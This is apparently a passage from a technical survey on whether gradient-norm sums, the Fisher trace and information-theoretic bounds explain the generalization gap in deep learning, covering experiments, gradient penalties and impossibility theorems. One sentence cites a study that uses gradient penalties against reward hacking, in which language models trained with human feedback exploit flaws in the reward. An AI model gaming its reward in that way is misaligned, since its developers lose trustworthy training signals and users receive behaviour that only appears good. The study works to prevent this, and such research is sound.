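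The fraction describes the shape of the path, regardless of its overall length. For 100 equal steps, it is 1/101 (about 0.01) if they all go in the same direction, 1/2 if they are at right angles to each other, and 1 if they lead back to the starting point. Doubling every step leaves all three values unchanged, so the fraction is only an indirect test of the accumulated gradient norm.

Balsubramani first trained a two-layer network on 1,257 images of handwritten digits with five optimizers, stopping each at the same training loss. The test errors differed by a factor of at most 1.53, while the fractions differed by a factor of 31. Plain SGD had the smallest fraction and took 567 steps, compared with 29 for RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight.

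When Balsubramani varied the learning rate of the digit network, test error was lowest at 0.1, but the fraction kept rising with the learning rate and so did not identify the best setting. In another series, 15% of the labels were random and the width of the network varied. Test error peaked when the network had about as many weights as there were training images, a pattern known as double descent, but the fraction showed nothing unusual there. Among the 14 networks that fitted all their training data, the rank correlation with test error was equally strong for the fraction (−0.91) and the training loss (+0.91).

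The larger experiment used ten optimizers and three random seeds to train two networks, a small image network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a small character-level language model. Balsubramani compared the optimizers at the lowest training loss that all of them reached. The rank correlation between the fraction and the generalization gap was +0.41 on ResNet-20 and −0.18 on the language model. The language model's correlation is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.37), but the difference between the two networks is probably real (p = 0.03).

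Momentum accounts for much of this. On both networks, the optimizers with momentum, which keep a running average of past gradients, had lower fractions than all the others. Their gaps were smaller by 0.08 on average on ResNet-20, but larger by 0.014 on the language model. Within each group of optimizers, Balsubramani found no reliable correlation. The positive result on ResNet-20 could therefore reflect any effect of momentum on generalization.

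Another test is closer to the sums in the theorems because it doesn't divide by the distance travelled. Balsubramani added up the squared gradients over the first fifth of each run, in each optimizer's own scaling, and used the total to predict the final losses. Its average rank correlation with the final test loss was +0.07, positive for all three seeds on ResNet-20 and negative for all three on the language model. Its correlation with the final training loss was +0.11, whereas the training loss after the first fifth of the run had a correlation of +0.78 with the final training loss.

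### Large comparisons of generalization measures

A measure that works in one experiment often fails when something else varies. The 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues and a 2020 study by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues both showed this in large comparisons. According to Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, both studies mostly tested whether changing a setting moves the measure and the gap in the same direction. No single measure explained generalization under every kind of change. Measures of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, did best overall in the 2019 study.

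Later results make sharpness look like a less dependable predictor of the generalization gap. Balsubramani trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that larger batches led to sharper minima and wider gaps, as expected. Across optimizers the relation was reversed, with the Lion optimizer reaching the flattest minimum but having the widest gap. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a similar reversal for the language model GPT-2, trained on Wikipedia text with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. With AdamW, a version of Adam standard for language models, sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap. Measures based on the long-run behaviour of the training process had more consistent positive correlations.

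Zhang and Louis test generalization measures by making a small change to training that hardly affects the test error and checking whether the measure also hardly changes. One of their examples is the path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network. For ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, the path norm was about 100,000 with SGD, about 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate, and at least 100,000 when they lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. The test error was similar in all three cases. The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training images.

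Besides being stable under such changes, a measure needs to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. A PAC-Bayes measure that varied much less with the training settings gave almost the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set ranked the datasets correctly, but it ignores the training path, so it can't explain why two optimizers generalize differently on the same data.

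Zhang and Louis also use a symmetry found in many networks with normalization layers, where multiplying the weights by a constant c leaves the output unchanged. This symmetry is also useful for judging gradient sums. After the rescaling, the gradient is c times smaller, and the step size must be c² times larger for the network to learn in the same way. The product η‖g‖² then stays the same, as does β in SGLD. A sum weighted by step size is therefore unchanged, but an unweighted average such as G shrinks by a factor of c², even though the original and rescaled networks make identical predictions throughout training.

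### Penalizing the gradient norm

If large gradients cause overfitting, making them smaller should narrow the gap. One way to do this is to add the gradient norm to the training objective:

L_S(w) + λ‖∇L_S(w)‖

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the norm is Hu, where H is the Hessian and u is the unit vector in the direction of ∇L_S. Calculating H directly would be far too expensive, but two ordinary gradients a small distance ρ apart give a good approximation:

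Hu ≈ (∇L_S(w + ρu) − ∇L_S(w)) / ρ

With α = λ/ρ, the gradient of the whole objective becomes

(1 − α) ∇L_S(w) + α ∇L_S(w + ρu)

*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) points out that α = 1 gives sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates the gradient a short distance uphill from the current weights. Penalizing the gradient norm is therefore also a way to look for flat minima, so any benefit could come from flatness rather than from a smaller sum of squared gradient norms.

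A penalty can change the full-batch sum itself, which otherwise equals the fall in training loss under gradient flow. With a penalty of (γ/2)‖∇L_S‖², the weights follow dw/dt = −∇L_S − γH∇L_S, and differentiating the training loss as before gives

full-batch sum = fall in training loss − γ ∫₀ᵀ ∇L_Sᵀ H ∇L_S dt

The last integral is positive where the loss curves upward along the gradient, so the sum is smaller for the same fall in loss. This describes how the penalty affects the sum, but not how it affects the gap.

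Gradient penalties are now used beyond ordinary classification. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes the squared gradient norm when training language models to earn a high reward, to stop them from exploiting flaws in the reward. The paper motivates the method with the link between flat minima and a small generalization gap, but reward hacking is a different problem from the gap between training and test loss.

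### The early Fisher trace

Some of the most detailed experiments on gradient penalties are in Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They study the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is an average squared gradient norm per example:

Tr(F) = average over x and ŷ of ‖∇ℓ(w, (x, ŷ))‖²

The Fisher trace uses inputs x from the training set but labels ŷ drawn at random from the model's predictions, so it differs from the average squared gradient in the per-example sum, which uses the recorded labels. In a two-class model that gives probability p to the recorded label, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)² for that label, and to p(1 − p) on average for a label drawn from the model. At p = 0.9, these factors are 0.01 and 0.09. At p = 0.1, as might happen with a wrong label, they are 0.81 and 0.09. Examples whose recorded labels have low probability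 under the model therefore add a lot to the per-example sum, but not to the Fisher trace.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the trace once, when the training loss first passed a fixed threshold, between epochs 2 and 7. For ResNets on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a lower trace at that point correlated with higher final test accuracy. But each graph covers only three learning rates, so anything else that changes steadily with the learning rate would show a similar correlation. A second set of experiments, with different batch sizes, gave a similar result.

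A high early trace doesn't imply a large accumulated sum. In four CIFAR settings, a learning rate 10 to 30 times below the best one raised the peak of the trace by a factor of 2.1 to 4.0. But the peak multiplied by the learning rate was at least 2.5 times lower than with the best rate, so each step added less to a sum weighted by step size, even though these runs overfitted more.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether the trace itself matters by penalizing the squared norm of the minibatch gradient, calculated with labels drawn from the model. The table compares training with and without this Fisher penalty, using the best learning rate and standard data augmentation. All numbers are percentages, and the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

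| Network and data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 99.9 → 93.7 | 54.7 → 60.0 | 45.2 → 33.7 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 98.6 → 93.1 | 59.8 → 65.1 | 38.8 → 28.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 69.5 → 71.5 | 30.5 → 28.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.8 → 97.5 | 74.4 → 74.2 | 24.3 → 23.3 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 → 98.9 | 87.2 → 87.5 | 10.4 → 11.4 |

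In the first two rows, slightly more than half of the narrowing comes from lower training accuracy. In the third, all of it comes from better test accuracy. The changes in test accuracy in the last two rows are within the variation between seeds.

The difference between the gap and the test error is even clearer with the small learning rate. On TinyImageNet, the Fisher penalty reduced the gap from 47.4 to 24.3 points, but only 4.2 points of that reduction came from higher test accuracy. The other 18.9 came from lower training accuracy. A plain penalty on the minibatch gradient, computed with the recorded labels, gave almost the same test accuracy (56.4%, compared with 56.7% for the Fisher penalty) but left a gap of 37.4 points.

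The size of the trace doesn't fully determine test accuracy either. For the small network on CIFAR-10, the plain penalty and a penalty calculated with uniformly random labels both reduced the peak of the trace to about 25, but test accuracy was 75.7% with the plain penalty and 79.8% with the random-label penalty.

When Jastrzębski and colleagues switched the penalty on later in training, final test accuracy was significantly worse, although a short delay at the start seemed to help. This suggests that large gradients do the most harm early on, but the discounted sums of Mou and colleagues give early gradients the least weight. These sums still lead to valid upper bounds, but they may be a poor guide to which gradients affect the gap.

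The penalty had its strongest effect when some training labels were wrong. With 25% random labels in CIFAR-100, it raised the test accuracy of VGG-11 from 41.7% to 60.2%. It also slowed the learning of correct labels, lowering training accuracy on correctly labelled images from 99.8% to 79.5%. As with Wang and Mao's gradient clipping, the penalty might therefore work only by stopping the network from learning. To check this, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks at the same training accuracy on the correctly labelled images and found that those trained with the penalty had memorized fewer of the random labels. Slower learning alone therefore cannot explain the improvement.

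## Cases where the sum provably cannot explain the gap

The experiments leave open whether a better formula or more careful measurement would let gradient sums predict the generalization gap. Several mathematical results rule this out in particular cases.

### The same function with different gradients

A ReLU network applies max(x, 0) to the numbers in its hidden layers. Multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies max(x, 0) by c, so the network computes the same function if we multiply all the weights of one layer by c and divide those of the next by c. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this symmetry to show that the flatness of a minimum can be changed at will, and the same rescaling changes the gradients.

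The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b, that computes a·max(bx, 0). The training set has two points, both with x = 1, with labels 1 and 3. The loss is half the squared error. Starting from a = b = 1, the network outputs 1, and gradient flow raises this to 2, the average label. With c = 10, the rescaled network starts from a = 0.1 and b = 10. Under gradient flow it passes through the same functions, only faster, and ends with the same gap.

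| | Start at a = 1, b = 1 | Start at a = 0.1, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared full-batch gradient at the start | 2 | 100.01 |
| Full-batch sum for the whole run | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth of the per-example sum at the end, per unit of time | 4 | 100.07 |

The full-batch sum is the same in both networks because it equals the fall in training loss. The per-example sum grows 25 times as fast in the rescaled network, and a larger c would make the difference arbitrarily large. Γ has the same problem because it contains the per-example sum.

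The two runs can also separate when the steps are finite. Gradient descent is unstable at the final weights for step sizes above 0.5 in the original network and above 0.02 in the rescaled one. In experiments with larger networks, *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) found that the large gradients after a rescaling can move SGD away from the function it had reached.

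Ordinary Langevin noise breaks the symmetry, because noise in a now has ten times the effect on the output. To restore the symmetry, we have to divide the noise in a by 10 and multiply the noise in b by 10. As in networks with normalization layers, the step sizes have to change by the squares of these factors, to η/100 for a and 100η for b. The rescaled run is then the original run in different units. At the first step, the squared gradients are 100 for a and 0.01 for b, so each weight still adds η to the sum.

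The KL divergence also stays the same if the reference run undergoes the same change of variables. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses the general rule that an invertible change of variables preserves KL divergence when applied to both distributions. A sum that multiplies every squared gradient by one common step size can change under such a transformation.

Another way to deal with the symmetry is to treat all rescaled copies of a network as one object before comparing distributions. By the data-processing inequality, this cannot increase the KL divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies this to PAC-Bayes bounds, using an approximation that searches for the best rescaling. It reports that this often made vacuous bounds non-vacuous. But *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that rescaling is one of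 many ways to change the weights without changing the function, so invariance to it does not guarantee a good measure.

### Convex problems that defeat the information bounds

Most SGLD bounds work by limiting how much information the final weights contain about the dataset. The sum is an upper limit on that information, so if the information is large while the gap is small, no estimate of the gradients can make such a bound tight.

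Some of these cases come from stochastic convex optimization, where each example's loss is a convex function of the weights, its gradient has length at most L, and the weights stay within a distance R of the origin. An algorithmic stability argument shows that gradient descent with about n² very small steps achieves a gap of order LR/√n in any number of dimensions. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) found in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* that information bounds could not prove the same result.

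Their simpler construction uses the loss −⟨w, z⟩, where each example z is a vector of length 2n² with a 1 in one random position and zeros elsewhere. With n = 100 training examples, gradient descent takes 10,000 steps of size 0.001 from w = 0. If the training examples are all different, the final weights are 0.1 in the 100 positions where a training example has its 1, and zero in the other 19,900. The training loss is −0.1 and the population risk is −0.0005, so the gap is about 0.1.

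The weights are a complete list of the training examples. Given pairs of examples, one from each pair used for training, anyone can tell from the weights which one was used if all 2n examples are distinct. For large n, the chance of this is about 37%, which is enough to keep the conditional mutual information (CMI), the information that the weights reveal about these choices, proportional to n. The resulting bound on the gap never falls below about 1.4, however large n is.

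Bounds that consider one example at a time, or only the losses instead of the weights, fail in the same way. When applied to gradient descent without noise, the information terms behind the SGLD bounds of Negrea and colleagues and the 2020 bound with the statistical test therefore fail too.

Γ does not depend on information. In this example the full-batch sum is 0.1 and the per-example sum is 10, so Γ is 2√(0.1 × 10/100) = 0.2, about twice the gap. The gradients themselves are therefore a good guide to the gap here, and the difficulty comes from converting them into information.

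### Whether noise helps

Adding noise to this example makes the information finite, but the noise acts in 20,000 directions. β must be at least 400,000 to keep the total noise no longer than the learned weights, which have length 1. At β = 400,000, the path divergence is 10,000 nats and the bound is about 14. This example does not settle the question, because there is almost nothing to learn and more noise would do little harm.

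Haghifam and colleagues settle it for Gaussian noise added to the final weights, using a problem in which noise is costly. Each example is a string of d fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the loss is

Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ² + λ⟨w, z⟩ + max(0, w₁, …, w_d)

with a small λ. The number of coordinates, d, is 1.5n²2ⁿ. With n = 10 this is 153,600, and about 150 coordinates are zero in every training example. In those coordinates the first two terms have no effect on training, and the last term moves each weight by one step, or 0.014. The first term keeps the other weights close to zero.

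The final weights mark the 150 coordinates. A fresh example would be zero in all of them with probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the marks identify the training examples almost perfectly. The generalization gap is still small because the weights have moved only about 0.17, and this distance shrinks as 1/√n.

Noise with variance σ² per weight raises the population risk by about σ²d/2. Keeping that rise below 0.01 requires σ to be at most about 0.0004, which is far too small to hide marks of size 0.014. For large n, the information term plus the changes in the two losses stays above a positive constant for every σ, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. The corresponding PAC-Bayes bounds are also vacuous with constant probability, at least when the prior is the average posterior.

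This trade-off also applies to the virtual noise of Wang and Mao. The theorem of Haghifam and colleagues does not cover the bound of Neu and colleagues, in which the changes in the two losses can cancel. Haghifam and colleagues exclude such cancellation because it allows a circular answer, in which infinite noise removes all information and the correction term equals the original gap. Their theorem also doesn't cover SGLD, because SGLD adds noise at every step and the noise affects later gradients.

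### Every accurate algorithm

Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, does cover SGLD, because the result holds for every learning algorithm. The problem is mean estimation again, with the loss ‖w − z‖², but each coordinate of an example is now a biased coin flip, either 1/√d or −1/√d. If an algorithm needs n examples to get within ε of the lowest possible population risk, there is a choice of biases for which

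I(S; W) ≥ Σᵢ I(W; zᵢ) ≥ constant × d/(ε⁵n⁶)

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof begins with a *fingerprinting lemma* from privacy research. If an algorithm estimates a coin's bias better than a blind guess, its output must correlate with the flips it saw. Livni shows that this correlation implies a minimum amount of information, and adds up the contributions of the d coordinates.

The second inequality concerns the information about each individual example, so the result limits bounds based on any of the three gradient sums. For SGLD to remain accurate, β times each sum must grow with d.

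Noise can't keep the PAC-Bayes bound small unless training is less accurate. Once the Langevin diffusion has settled, its noise adds d/(2β) to the population risk, where d is the number of weights and β is the inverse temperature. With a million weights, keeping this increase below 0.01 requires β to be at least 50 million. If the training loss falls by 0.1, the path divergence is then at least 1.25 million nats, and the bound with 50,000 examples is at least 5.

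The theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes than this calculation suggests. An algorithm with the usual error of 1/√n must carry information of order d/n^3.5, which makes the bound on the gap of order √d/n^2.25. By this formula, the bound exceeds the true error only when d exceeds n^3.5, although Livni writes that it does so when d is much larger than n. For 50,000 examples, the threshold is about 3 × 10¹⁶ weights, and the constant in the proof, around 10⁻²⁹, raises it further.

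The result is stronger for algorithms whose training loss is within 1/n of the minimum. Their information is at least of order d/n, so the bound is at least of order √d/n, while their excess error is about 1/n. A classical argument also limits the gap to order 1/√n for all weights in the unit ball at once, so the problem is very easy by other standards.

### Conditional mutual information and later replies

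CMI seemed like it might avoid this problem, because it can't exceed n log 2 nats in any dimension. Training on a random subset of √n examples keeps CMI below √n, but the resulting bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Livni asked whether any algorithm could have both an error of order 1/√n and a CMI clearly below √n.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in a problem with the loss −⟨w, z⟩ and at least about n² log n dimensions, every algorithm with error ε has a conditional mutual information (CMI) of at least order 1/ε² for some data distribution. At the best possible error, 1/√n, this is of order n, so the bound on the gap does not shrink as the sample size n grows. For strongly convex losses the minimum CMI is of order 1/ε, which again makes the bound useless at the optimal sample size. The same result holds when the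 information is measured one example at a time, so it also applies to the 2020 bound with the statistical test.

These are worst cases for convex optimization. In classification with zero training error, CMI does give nearly optimal rates, according to Attias and colleagues.

Later papers changed what the information refers to. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) combines information with algorithmic stability, which resolves the counterexample of Haghifam and colleagues. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) instead projects the final weights onto a few random directions and adds noise to the projection. Its bound combines the CMI of these compressed weights with the difference between their generalization gap and that of the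 original weights.

For the linear loss, projecting onto a single random direction is enough, because a random projection preserves inner products on average. Hiding the one resulting number takes far less noise than hiding thousands. The bound becomes 8LR/√n for every algorithm, data distribution and dimension, including the counterexamples of Attias and colleagues. It also covers the loss in Livni's problem, because the squared lengths of w and z do not affect the expected gap. For a broader class of non-convex problems, based on linear functions of the weights, the rate is n^(−1/4).

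This restores the guarantee but does not make the gradients predictive, because the value 8LR/√n is the same for every run and so cannot rank runs by their gap. Sefidgaran and colleagues also derive bounds for SGD and SGLD restricted to a subspace, and these bounds do depend on differences between gradients on training and test data. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) continues the work on these limits for a version of CMI that uses differences between losses.

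### Identical runs with different gaps

Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Their comparison prompted Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, to ask more generally whether any bound could be close to the true error for all algorithms and all data distributions.

Gastpar and colleagues first consider bounds that use only the training set and the trained model. Suppose there are d possible inputs, any labelling of them is possible, and the model has fitted n = d/2 of them. The algorithm may have ignored the data and always output this model, which happens to be correct everywhere. Or it may have chosen at random among all models that fit, in which case about half of the model's answers on unseen inputs are wrong and its error is at least about 1/4. The training set and the model are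 the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 1/8 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that this happens for about half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Two runs can end at the same weights with different gradient sums, so the sum belongs to a second class of bounds, which may also depend on the training algorithm. For this class, the theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some sufficiently rich set of tasks well, no estimate based on the algorithm and the training set can be accurate for all distributions.

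Learning parity functions is one example. The input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even. Fewer than d examples never determine the hidden set, and any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. If training finds the parity function that generated the labels, the gap is zero. If the labels came from a different parity function that agrees on the training examples, the gap is 0.5. The training data are the same in both cases, so with the same random seed, every step, every gradient and all three gradient sums are also the same.

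For algorithms that fit the data and favour a certain subset of parities, Gastpar and colleagues prove that every estimate of the gap is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14. For a similar problem with 11 classes, estimates are hardly better than flipping a coin, since the error is at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4.

The upper bounds for SGLD are consistent with this. With enough noise, these bounds can be small for every distribution, but SGLD then cannot fit such parities reliably from so few examples. The theorem also does not apply to quantities that use the population gradient, like the gradient variance of Neu and colleagues, or that use gradients on fresh examples, because these differ between the two cases.

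Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may interpret their results differently. Their definition of overparameterization requires a collection of distributions that no algorithm can learn from n examples, and one can object that real data are not like this, or that a bound can be useful without being tight everywhere. They recommend that anyone proposing a new bound either name the distributions for which it should be tight or assume something about the algorithm that rules out the trade-off. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends the question from classification errors to the probability of any event that depends on the training data.

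The SGLD bounds based on gradient sums hold for any data distribution, so they do not identify a class of distributions for which the sum estimates the gap well. The random-label experiments suggest where to look for one, because random labels break the link between similar images, which otherwise tend to share a label. A theorem showing that the sum estimates the gap well would have to assume some link of this kind between the training examples and unseen ones.
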